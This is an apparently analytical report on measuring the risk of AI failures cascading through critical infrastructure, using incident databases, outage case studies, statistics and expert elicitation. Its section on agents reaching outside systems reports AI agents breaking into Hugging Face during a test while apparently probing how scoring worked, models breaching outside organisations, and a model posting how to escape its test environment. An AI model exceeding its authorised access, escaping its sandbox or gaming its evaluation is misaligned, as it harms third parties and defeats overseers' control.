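The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, and editors review them and give each separate incident a number. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By the end of July, incident numbers had reached 1,618.

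The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause, harm and severity. The tracker adds no incidents of its own. Mylius (2025) writes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that his tool has the model first summarise an incident and list the harms. The model then rates their severity in a separate step, without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity ratings may differ from a person's by one or two points in about one incident in five.

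The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers events from news articles. It listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026, roughly ten times as many as AIID, but the two totals measure different things. One OECD entry is a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in simulated environments. Another, *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), concerns hackers who used AI-written scripts against industrial controllers in energy, water and manufacturing. That is a real infrastructure event but not an AI failure, because the AI did what the hackers wanted.

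None of these totals is a count of AI failures in critical infrastructure. The closest of the MIT tracker's ten categories of harm is "damage to infrastructure", which fits badly because a faulty forecast can black out a city without damaging any infrastructure.

### Three months of entries, checked by title

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026. The largest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence operations, with 25. Another 18 involve robots, driverless cars and other machines, and 11 involve AI agents or cybersecurity.

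Judging by the titles, none of the 148 was a power, water, telecoms or payments outage. These are the nearest cases, as reported:

| Reported incident | Connection with critical infrastructure | Limits as evidence about cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Google's alert system underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions | Wrong output in a public warning service | The earthquake did the damage to other services |
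| Facial-verification failures contributed to disrupted access to social grants in South Africa | Payments that people live on | One service, with no sign of spread |
| A Waymo robotaxi obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin | A transport failure that affected health care | One car and one ambulance |
| OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test | Action outside authorised scope | Hugging Face hosts AI models and does not run a utility |

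The ambulance case has the structure of a very small cascade. It shows that a cross-sector effect can appear in the database, but it provides no data for calculating a dependency coefficient.

This check covers three months of additions to one database, so it may have missed a relevant case among the earlier entries, in the OECD's much longer list or in a utility's private files. An analyst should therefore write "we found no documented AI failure that spread across several sectors and had measured recovery times" and list the places searched, rather than claim that no such failure has ever happened.

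### AI agents that reached outside systems

The 2026 record contains several cases of AI systems acting outside their authorised scope. The best-documented case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

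According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. In the invented recovery table, the water company needed eight hours to work out what had gone wrong. That now looks optimistic for a failure that crosses from one organisation to another.

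Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The AI Incident Database also lists an April case in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reportedly posted on public websites details of how to break out of its test environment.

These cases make the first steps of some scenarios more believable, since agents did leave their assigned tasks and get into other people's computers. They provide no evidence about the later steps. The reports describe break-ins and leaks during developers' own tests, and an agent with a narrow job at a power company would have different tools, permissions and supervision.

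### Events that nobody reports

An editor wrote in an earlier roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) that the incidents it collects are always a fraction of those that go unreported. MIT slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, make the same point. Under-reporting may be worse than average in infrastructure. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper about India, attributes under-reporting in critical infrastructure to databases that are voluntary and too general. It adds that organisations hesitate to report and have little incentive to do so.

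The record also depends on what editors look for. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than 2 million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to search local coverage and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Gaps in the record must be an unreliable measure too, and the lack of water and power failures may be partly because no editor has searched utilities' outage reports as thoroughly.

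The events missing from the record are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that AI tools at water companies produce 100 dangerous forecasts in a year, staff catch 95 of them, and the other five leave customers without water. The public can hear only about those five. An analyst working from press reports would count only one-twentieth of the dangerous forecasts and conclude that staff never catch them, when manual fallback had worked 95% of the time.

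### No measure of exposure

Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate. Two failures in a year would be an annual rate of 10% per company if 20 companies used the tool, but 0.1% if 2,000 did. Crichton and colleagues could not establish how many organisations in water, energy or finance used AI at all. Even a count of users would not be enough, because a tool that controls pumps directly all year has many more chances to do harm than one that advises staff for an hour a week.

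Without this information, trends are very hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that incidents rated high for national security impact rose from 10 in 2023 to 29 in 2024. The increase could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use of the same systems or more thorough reporting. The OECD found that AI incidents had recently attracted more media attention but made up a smaller share of all AI news. More articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower that share even if AI systems were no safer.

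### Too little technical detail

Databases that rely on news coverage usually can't show how much service was lost, what failed next, or when each service came back, because journalists rarely know these details. Mylius told TIME that the AI Incident Database (AIID) groups very different technologies together, from driverless cars to chatbots, which makes patterns hard to see.

Records of ordinary outages are more useful in this respect. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a public dashboard that compares incidents by sector, with the number of users affected and the duration in hours. If an incident hits several sectors, the dashboard counts all its users in each one, so adding the sector totals together would count those users more than once. But an analyst can still see that one event reached more than one sector.

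*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a similar form for AI incidents. The form would distinguish network disruptions from declines in service quality, grade severity up to a nationwide outage, and record causes such as a misconfigured AI system or human error. These fields would help distinguish kinds of AI failure, but estimating impact would also require the time at which each affected sector recovered.

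Better reporting forms will solve only part of the problem. Nuclear engineers break an accident into component failures they can name in advance, then look for data on each one. Jackson and colleagues argue that this approach suits AI poorly because AI's decision logic is opaque and it can fail in ways that hide the error. An operator can't record the cause of a mistaken forecast that looked reasonable.

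### The outages of November 2026

Attribution became a subject of public argument in November 2026, when several large systems failed within six days. The table lists the main cases and what was known about them by early December.

| Outage | Stated cause | Position on AI | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 email, 12–13 November | A dormant defect in a software fix, triggered by heavy load | Microsoft ruled it out | Detailed company report |
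| US ground stop, 13 November | A new router that flooded the air traffic network with messages | Government said its new AI tool played no role | Preliminary analysis, with a different account from the contractor |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | No specific denial reported | Brief company statement |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | No specific denial reported | Brief company statement |
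| National Security Agency (NSA) internal network, 17 November | Routine maintenance | Officials linked it to security patches that followed AI-assisted discoveries | Brief official statements |

In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, Marcus Rogers of Purdue Polytechnic Institute asked how organisations that did not yet know the cause of the failures could be sure it wasn't a cyberattack. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind them but said nobody could rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency, "such as AI".

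Whether coincidence is improbable depends on how often large outages normally happen, and Marlin gave no figure. If they occur independently and average one a week, the chance of six or more in at least one week of the year is about 3%. With an average of two a week, it rises to 58%. A fairly small change in what counts as "large" could therefore determine whether such a week is unusual.

Rob Karas, an official at CISA, gave something closer to a base rate at a conference on 18 November (MeriTalk, 2026). His team had compared the previous week's network outages with those of the preceding 52 weeks and found them up a little, but not significantly. This weakens the argument from coincidence only slightly, because Karas gave no numbers, the week his team examined seems to have ended before the JPMorgan, Apple and NSA failures, and in a tally of outages the loss of a small website counts the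 same as a national ground stop. Karas acknowledged that the ground stop and the Microsoft outage were big events.

**Microsoft** has published the fullest explanation. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that a fix deployed in July contained a defect that caused no trouble for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service switched to the set of servers that also handled email, a routine step to improve reliability. Nearly 14% of those servers were already out of service. The extra load triggered the defect, and traffic from each failed server moved to the others. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Recovery took almost 24 hours, partly because the normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change made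 months earlier. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company's review ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. Outsiders still have to rely on Microsoft's account, but the detailed mechanism makes it much easier to check than a bare denial would be.

The outage also affected AI services. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the tools that connect their models to Microsoft email. A keyword search for AI products affected that day would find several, and someone compiling a database carelessly could record the outage as an AI failure.

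**The ground stop.** Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART, a new AI tool at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had played no role in the ground stop. Four days after it, he also said the root cause was still unclear. Later evidence supports him on AI. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) covers FAA head Bryan Bedford's testimony to Congress on 1 December. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had failed to install a router in October. He returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre-optic line had a fault. The resulting flood of messages made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights.

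The contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Bedford's account overlaps with this one but puts more of the responsibility on the contractor's technician and less on the equipment. Another router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned, which suggests that one bad installation may not fully explain the failure. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the FAA's analysis as preliminary.

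The explanations in the JPMorgan and Apple cases, "software bug" and "internal update", fit almost any cause, including a mistake by an AI coding tool. The JPMorgan case also shows how one failure can look like several. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* notes that customers of other banks had trouble only when they dealt with Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank. Complaints about those banks rose on outage-tracking websites even though their own systems may have been working. An analyst who relied on the complaints could mistake one bank's failure for a common-cause failure across the industry.

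The NSA outage is the hardest case to classify. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that AI had helped find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that an urgent security alert followed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that patching after the alert had stopped some systems from restarting, including at the NSA. If he is right, AI contributed to the outage by working well, so this was not an AI failure. But an estimate of all AI's effects on infrastructure would still include it, and such outages may become more common as AI finds more weaknesses.

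On present evidence, none of the five should be counted as an AI failure. The evidence is good for Microsoft, fairly good for the ground stop and thin for JPMorgan and Apple. A database with a single yes-or-no field for AI involvement would not show these differences. A better database would record who identified the cause, what evidence they published and whether they had a reason to prefer that explanation.

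### What zero events can prove

Suppose an analyst searches carefully and finds no AI-caused cascade across several sectors in the past three years. If such events happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

*P*(none) = e^(−λ*T*)

The 95% upper bound on the event rate λ is the rate at which the chance of seeing no events in *T* years falls to 5%. Solving for λ gives ln(20)/*T*, or roughly 3/*T*. With three years of data, the bound is about one event a year.

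| True average rate | Chance of no events in three years |
|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 97% |
| One in 10 years | 74% |
| One in 2 years | 22% |
| One a year | 5% |

Three years without a cascade are therefore good evidence against a rate of several a year, but they do little to distinguish one a decade from one a century. Lowering the upper bound to one a decade would take 30 such years. Reaching 30 would mean counting years when the AI in use was security software that scanned for anomalies, as it has since the 1990s, and those years provide little evidence about AI agents that write outage plans.

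The bound of one cascade a year assumes that the three years were alike and that next year will be like them. Suppose the use of AI in infrastructure doubles every year and the risk rises in proportion. If the first year counts as one unit of exposure, the three years add up to seven (1 + 2 + 4), and the upper bound is 3/7, or about 0.43 cascades per unit. Next year would have eight units, so its bound would be about 3.4 cascades, even though the record contains none. New models may also be more reliable than old ones, or have more authority to act, and a record with no cascades can't show which effect is larger.

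The bound rises further if some events are never attributed to AI. People would almost certainly notice a cascade that left a city without power and water, but investigators might never trace it to an AI tool. If they identified the AI's role in only one case out of three, the bound that assumes constant conditions would rise from one event a year to three.

Exposure data would make the zero count more informative. If 200 utilities had each used a tool for three years without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/600, or 0.5% per utility per year. This assumes that the utilities fail independently. If they all take the same updates from one vendor, the 600 utility-years provide much less information, since a single bad update could affect all 200 at once.

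### Reporting duties

Voluntary databases are unlikely to fill these gaps, so several governments have turned to compulsory reporting. The EU AI Act has the rule closest to what an infrastructure analyst needs. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers must report such a disruption within two days of learning of it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents.

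The rule will produce little data soon. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties, with the first now due on 2 December 2027. The definitions are also narrow. A six-hour blackout is serious, but on a plain reading it isn't irreversible. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A demand forecasting tool may not count as a safety component, even if a bad forecast can lead to power cuts.

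US state laws mostly concern a different group of companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting. California's definition includes deaths or injuries from loss of control of such a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical six-hour outage, at $120 million, would fall far below that damage threshold. California's law would not cover a small predictive model that a water company bought from a specialist supplier, however much harm it did.

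Researchers have proposed broader reporting schemes. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) calls for mandatory reporting after deployment for AI systems that could threaten national security. The paper on Indian telecoms instead recommends adding AI incidents to the sector's existing rules, since India has no general AI law. The sector approach seems more promising for estimating cascades. Telecoms and power regulators already deal with the companies that know how long customers were cut off, whereas an AI developer may never learn that its model contributed to a power cut.

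Useful incident reporting would cover failures that staff caught in time and give separate recovery times for the AI system and the service. Regulators would also have to ask companies with nothing to report how many AI systems they run and what those systems can control. Without that information, regulators would have a better list of failures but couldn't calculate a failure rate.

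## Using blackouts and software outages in place of AI data

A hospital that loses mains power has the same generator and fuel tank whether a storm or a faulty AI forecast caused the outage. An analyst can therefore divide a cascade into an upstream part, which runs from the AI failure to the first loss of service, and a downstream part, which covers everything that fails as a result. There are almost no records of the upstream part, but blackouts, floods and software faults have provided many examples of the downstream part.

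*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates the initial disruption, which can be an autonomous failure, harmful use or an organisational mistake, from its consequences.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows why the split is useful. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page from the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another while voltage rose. Yet trains stopped, card payments failed and phone masts went dead as their batteries ran out, much as in any other blackout.

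The cause still matters if it also harms the services downstream. A storm that cuts the power may block the roads that repair crews need, which a bad forecast would not do. In one study of power grids, severe weather caused 32% of cascading events in Europe and 46% in Italy, according to EEPower's *Preventing a Dangerous Domino Effect in Europe's Power Grid*. Removing those events would make the data more comparable to AI failures but would discard about a third of the European events and nearly half of the Italian ones.

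### Cascades in the news

Much of the evidence on ordinary cascades comes from news reports. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) uses a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions reported by news media worldwide by June 2009. In Europe, fewer sectors started cascades than many models assume, and the reports hardly ever described two infrastructures disrupting each other.

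*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that cascades were not rare, but that they followed a small number of one-way paths out of energy and telecommunications, and most stopped quickly. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) reports that failures rarely reached infrastructure four or five steps from the start. In the three-sector example, the fourth and later steps likewise contribute only 0.008 to a combined loss of 0.65, or about 1%.

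These findings provide a check on dependency coefficients from other sources. The experts in Vancouver and Slovenia also put electricity and telecoms among the most important sectors, so they probably weren't just repeating conventional wisdom. Coefficients from national accounts match the findings less well. Jonkeren and colleagues cite the 2011 findings to justify modelling the Italian blackout of 2003 with 11 industries instead of 56, but the most connected industries in their table are land transport, finance and the workforce. The news reports seem the better guide because they describe services that stopped, while the accounts record sales.

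News reports can also miss dependencies. In 2004 a broken pipe flooded a major telecoms site in Rome. Stergiopoulos and colleagues list effects including closed check-in desks at Fiumicino airport and delays at banks and post offices. The city's power distributor also lost remote monitoring and control of its network. Journalists have little reason to report such a loss if the lights stay on, so dependencies of power on telecoms may be more common than the database suggests. Links can also be missed when the effect is far from the cause. After floods in York in the winter of 2015/16, damaged communications equipment cut off banking, broadband and emergency services up to 100 km away, according to *A systems framework for national assessment of climate risks to infrastructure*.

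Secondary accounts can disagree about how even a famous cascade began. Jonkeren and colleagues describe the 2003 Italian blackout as a series of power lines disconnecting. *A systems framework* instead mentions an internet hub that lost power and caused power stations to fail, apparently in the same blackout. Depending on the account used, an analyst might count the blackout as a failure that began in energy or as one that spread through telecoms.

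Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, because the typical cascade may account for little of the total harm. If 99 cascades cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the largest causes 91% of the losses.

### Four large outages

For large events, analysts have to rely on individual cases. Four of them cover both power and software.

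On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. A US-Canadian task force traced the blackout to Ohio power lines that touched overgrown trees. Alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had stopped working without the operators knowing. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the blackout's cost.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated how much the largest US companies lost.

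The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was the most significant power failure in Europe in over two decades, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). ENTSO-E's final report (2026) attributes it to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the collapse took about 90 seconds. CEOE, Spain's main business association, estimated the cost to the Spanish economy.

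On 20 October 2025, a timing bug at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) erased the address of a database that many other AWS services needed. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured losses.

| Event | Cause | Sectors reached | Recovery time | Loss estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast American blackout, 2003 | Trees, failed alarms and unaware operators | Water, transport, telecoms, industry | Up to 4 days in parts of the US, with rationing in Ontario for longer | $4.5–8.2 billion (Anderson Economic Group) |
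| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty security update | Airlines, hospitals, banks, emergency calls | Update withdrawn in 78 minutes, 97% of computers back after 6 days | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft (Parametrix) |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Loss of voltage control | Rail, telecoms, payments | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | €1.6 billion for Spain (CEOE) |
| AWS, 2025 | Timing bug in automated software | Banking, payments, government websites | About 15 hours | $38–581 million, insured losses only (CyberCube) |

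A larger figure in the loss column does not necessarily mean greater harm. Parametrix left out small companies and everyone outside the United States, and CyberCube counted only what insurers might pay. Even the blackout estimates are hard to compare. The middle of Anderson's range is about $130 for each person affected, while CEOE's figure is roughly €35 for each person in Spain and the estimate by Jonkeren and colleagues for Italy is less than €3. The American blackout lasted longer for many people than the Italian one, but that can hardly explain a gap of about 40 times. Much of the difference must come from what each estimate counted, so it is safer to use these cases for recovery times and affected sectors than for dollar totals.

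Recovery times also vary. *What are cascading disasters?* says that wide-area power failures happen about once a year worldwide and usually take days or weeks to fix. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain and Portugal restored power in less than a day, even though some early attempts to restart the grid failed. Their grids were largely undamaged, which would probably also be true after a bad AI forecast.

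### A transfer, step by step

Suppose a vendor's faulty update causes the shared AI fault from the three-sector example, with an initial loss of 0.30 in electricity, telecoms and water. The analyst wants to use past events to check the other inputs.

A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to the one being studied that analysts can use them to estimate its frequency or size. No past event matches the whole scenario, so the analyst needs a separate class for each input to the estimate. Blackouts without storm damage are suitable for estimating how much water systems depend on electricity. Faulty software updates are better for estimating how an AI fault would spread and how long it would take to remove.

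**List the differences and adjust each input.** The adjusted values below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Input | Past evidence | How an AI update differs | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water's coefficient for electricity | Blackouts of 6 to 12 hours: 0.4 | It doesn't, if the pumps and generators are the same | 0.4 |
| Time to find the cause and withdraw the update | CrowdStrike: 78 minutes | Bad pumping schedules don't crash computers | 2 days |
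| Time to remove the faulty version from 95% of sites | CrowdStrike: about 5 days | The vendor can replace many copies remotely | 2 days |
| Time to verify the repaired tool | No good match | A repaired computer visibly works, but a repaired forecast may not be right | 3 weeks |

The five days in the table come from fitting an exponential recovery curve to CrowdStrike's report that 97% of affected computers were back after six days. The same curve would reach 99% after eight days, but CrowdStrike reported that figure only after about ten. An analyst should likewise expect the last few water companies to take longer to recover than the curve predicts.

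These adjustments can change the estimate substantially. With the earlier recovery times of 10, 5 and 7 days, the water system loses about 2.0 days of normal supply during recovery from the shared fault. If engineers take two days to trace the shortage to the update, while losses stay at their settled levels, the system loses another 1.0 day of supply before recovery begins. An analyst who used CrowdStrike's 78 minutes for that delay would miss about a third of the total loss.

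**Widen the range.** Past events differ from each other, and the adjustments themselves may be wrong. Suppose 90% of past cases fall within a factor of 3 of the middle value, and the analyst thinks the move from ordinary software to AI could add an error of another factor of 3 in either direction. If the two errors are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the combined factor is

exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 4.7

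The two-day estimate for removing the faulty version then has a 90% range from about 10 hours to nine and a half days. The coefficient for water's dependence on electricity needs no extra widening, because the AI doesn't change how pumps respond to a power cut. Widening every input by the same amount would hide that the evidence for the downstream half is much better.

A single blackout or software outage can supply a central estimate of impact. It gives little information about how much impact varies between events, though it may show how much it varies between companies. After the CrowdStrike update, for example, Delta Air Lines was still cancelling hundreds of flights a day when its main rivals had largely recovered.

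### Lookalike distributions

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a statistical method for this kind of substitution. It uses a lookalike distribution, the range of outcomes from a similar process without AI, until there is enough data on the AI system itself.

Perrier builds one in two ways. The analyst can start with the old distribution unchanged, refit it as results from the AI system come in, and test whether its shape still suits them. Or the analyst can add a small chance of an extreme failure:

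*F*(AI) = (1 − ε) × *F*(ordinary) + ε × *F*(extreme)

Here each *F* is the probability that a delay or loss stays below a given size, and ε is the probability that an outcome comes from the extreme group. For example, an AI system that picks goods in a warehouse might usually be faster than people but have a 2% chance of a very long breakdown.

Perrier demonstrates the method on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. The model simulates the business with no AI, with AI in one stage and with AI in all three. One version of the model links the stages with a copula, which is a formula for making random quantities rise and fall together. The other uses a Markov chain, which moves the business between states such as normal operation and major failure. In the table, "Worst 5%" means the average result in the worst 5% of runs.

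| | No AI | AI in one stage | AI in all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: average | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Copula: worst 5% | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain: average | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Markov chain: worst 5% | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

Full use of AI makes the worst cases worse in both versions, but this follows from the assumption that AI has rare, extreme failures. Perrier also concludes that AI typically lowers the average, but it does so only in the copula version.

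The added tail goes wrong in the forecasting stage. Ordinary AI forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10, so their average size is about 8, but the supposedly extreme errors average only 3.7. An error above 20 is also less likely in the extreme group than in the ordinary one, so the added tail makes AI forecasting look slightly safer. Plotting the two groups before running the model would have revealed the problem.

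The CrowdStrike outage is a natural candidate for the extreme group in a model of faulty AI updates. Suppose an ordinary bad update disables a water company's AI tool for 4 hours, and 2% of bad updates disable it for 5 days. The average outage is 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 120, or 6.3 hours, and the rare case accounts for 38% of it. If the rare case lasted 20 days, the average would more than double to 13.5 hours. One outage gives a plausible length for the rare case, but it is not enough to estimate whether 2% or 0.2% of bad AI updates would last that long. Perrier leaves that percentage to expert judgment until data are available.

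In April 2010, a faulty update from the security company McAfee disabled Windows computers, including some in hospitals and shops, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. An analyst in 2023 who used that outage to predict the effects of the next bad security update would have been right about the mechanism and the slow manual repairs, but would probably have underestimated how many large companies it would disrupt at once. Analysts who use the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to estimate the effects of an AI failure may also underestimate how many companies it would disrupt if more utilities come to share a vendor.

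### Where the substitution fails

Past outages are a poor guide to AI failures that have features the outages lacked. Defenders of the method can reply that ordinary software already has most of these features, though the strength of that reply varies from case to case.

AI can produce wrong output that looks right, and blackout records don't capture the delay before anyone notices such an error, because a blackout is obvious from the start. But ordinary software can also fail silently, so an analyst can build a reference class from silent failures instead of outages. FirstEnergy's operators worked for more than an hour without realising that their alarms had failed, and the defect behind Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 had been present for months before it had any effect. These cases are still an imperfect match for AI errors, because a technician can test an alarm by triggering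 it, whereas nobody can fully check a forecast until the period it covers.

The reply is largely right about copies that fail alike. Klaver and Luiijf's *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* had already listed shared software and equipment among the sources of common-cause failure, and a CrowdStrike fault later caused such a failure on millions of computers. The calculation for a shared fault is the same whether the shared component is a security program or an AI model. It is hard to find out who uses the same AI model, but shared components can also be hidden in ordinary programs.

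**Agents that keep acting.** The recovery model assumes that the AI failure has stopped before repairs begin. Ordinary devices sometimes break this assumption. GFCE, an international forum on cybersecurity, describes an outage in New Zealand in which mobile phones tried to reconnect all at once and overloaded another part of the network. The phones repeated one simple action, which engineers could predict and limit, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated with one another. A similar agent inside a utility might respond to a blocked action by trying another, in which case repair times from the CrowdStrike or AWS outages would be too short. The analyst could run the model with the initial loss continuing for several days, but past outages provide no basis for choosing how many.

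Past recoveries often depended on people and simple equipment that the original fault had not touched. There are exceptions, such as the Rome flood, where water also stopped the backup generators from starting. When both the main system and its fallback use AI, a shared weakness could be harder to see. Suppose a company's main scheduling tool has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year, and past outages suggest that its fallback fails 10% of the time. The chance of losing both is 0.2%. If the fallback now uses the same AI model and fails in 80% of the cases when the main tool does, the chance is 1.6%, eight times higher. The old records would still give 10%, because they come from years when staff worked by hand. An analyst can check for this before using the records by asking both vendors which model their product runs on.

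## Eliciting the probabilities that concern AI itself

Past blackouts can show what happens after a region loses power, but not how often an AI system will cause the loss or how often the people and equipment meant to catch its mistakes will miss one. Records of AI incidents are little help in estimating these probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reaches the usual conclusion that early estimates of AI risk must rely heavily on expert judgment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses such judgment to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

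Experts have very little evidence for estimating directly how likely an AI failure is to black out a given region next year. In the main methods, analysts therefore break the event into steps and ask experts about each one.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published one of the most detailed methods in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. They developed the method on cyberattacks, and it has six steps:

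1. The analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their own examples would give 560 combinations, so they keep only realistic ones in which AI is likely to matter.
2. They split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful one.
3. They estimate a baseline for each factor, which is its value when attackers make little or no use of AI. Past incidents and published statistics supply most of these figures, and a specialist reviews them.
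4. They pick a measurable indicator of what AI systems can do. So far they have used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Experts link the indicator to the factors by answering questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI system can do, how likely is an attacker who uses it to succeed at this stage?"
6. The analysts fit a distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for annual damage.

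Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The baseline damage is then $10 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3% and each of the other three factors by a fifth, the damage rises to about $26 million a year.

SaferAI's researchers tested whether their reviewers were paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer can notice an implausible figure without knowing the right one.

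### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

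The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the models, in which a criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They answered in two rounds, following the IDEA procedure.

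For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In two of these models, attackers sabotage critical infrastructure (a small facility in one and a large facility in the other), and no human panel estimated the effect of AI in either.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of this difference arises because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

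Experts whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's ought to be less certain. The researchers tested this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.80, so some experts barely widened their ranges when their best guesses were far from the average. This isn't a test of calibration, since the whole group could be wrong. Two answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI capability.

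On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. When these values were multiplied together, the human and language-model estimates of how much AI increases total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues accept that the eight models without a human panel may therefore understate the risk.

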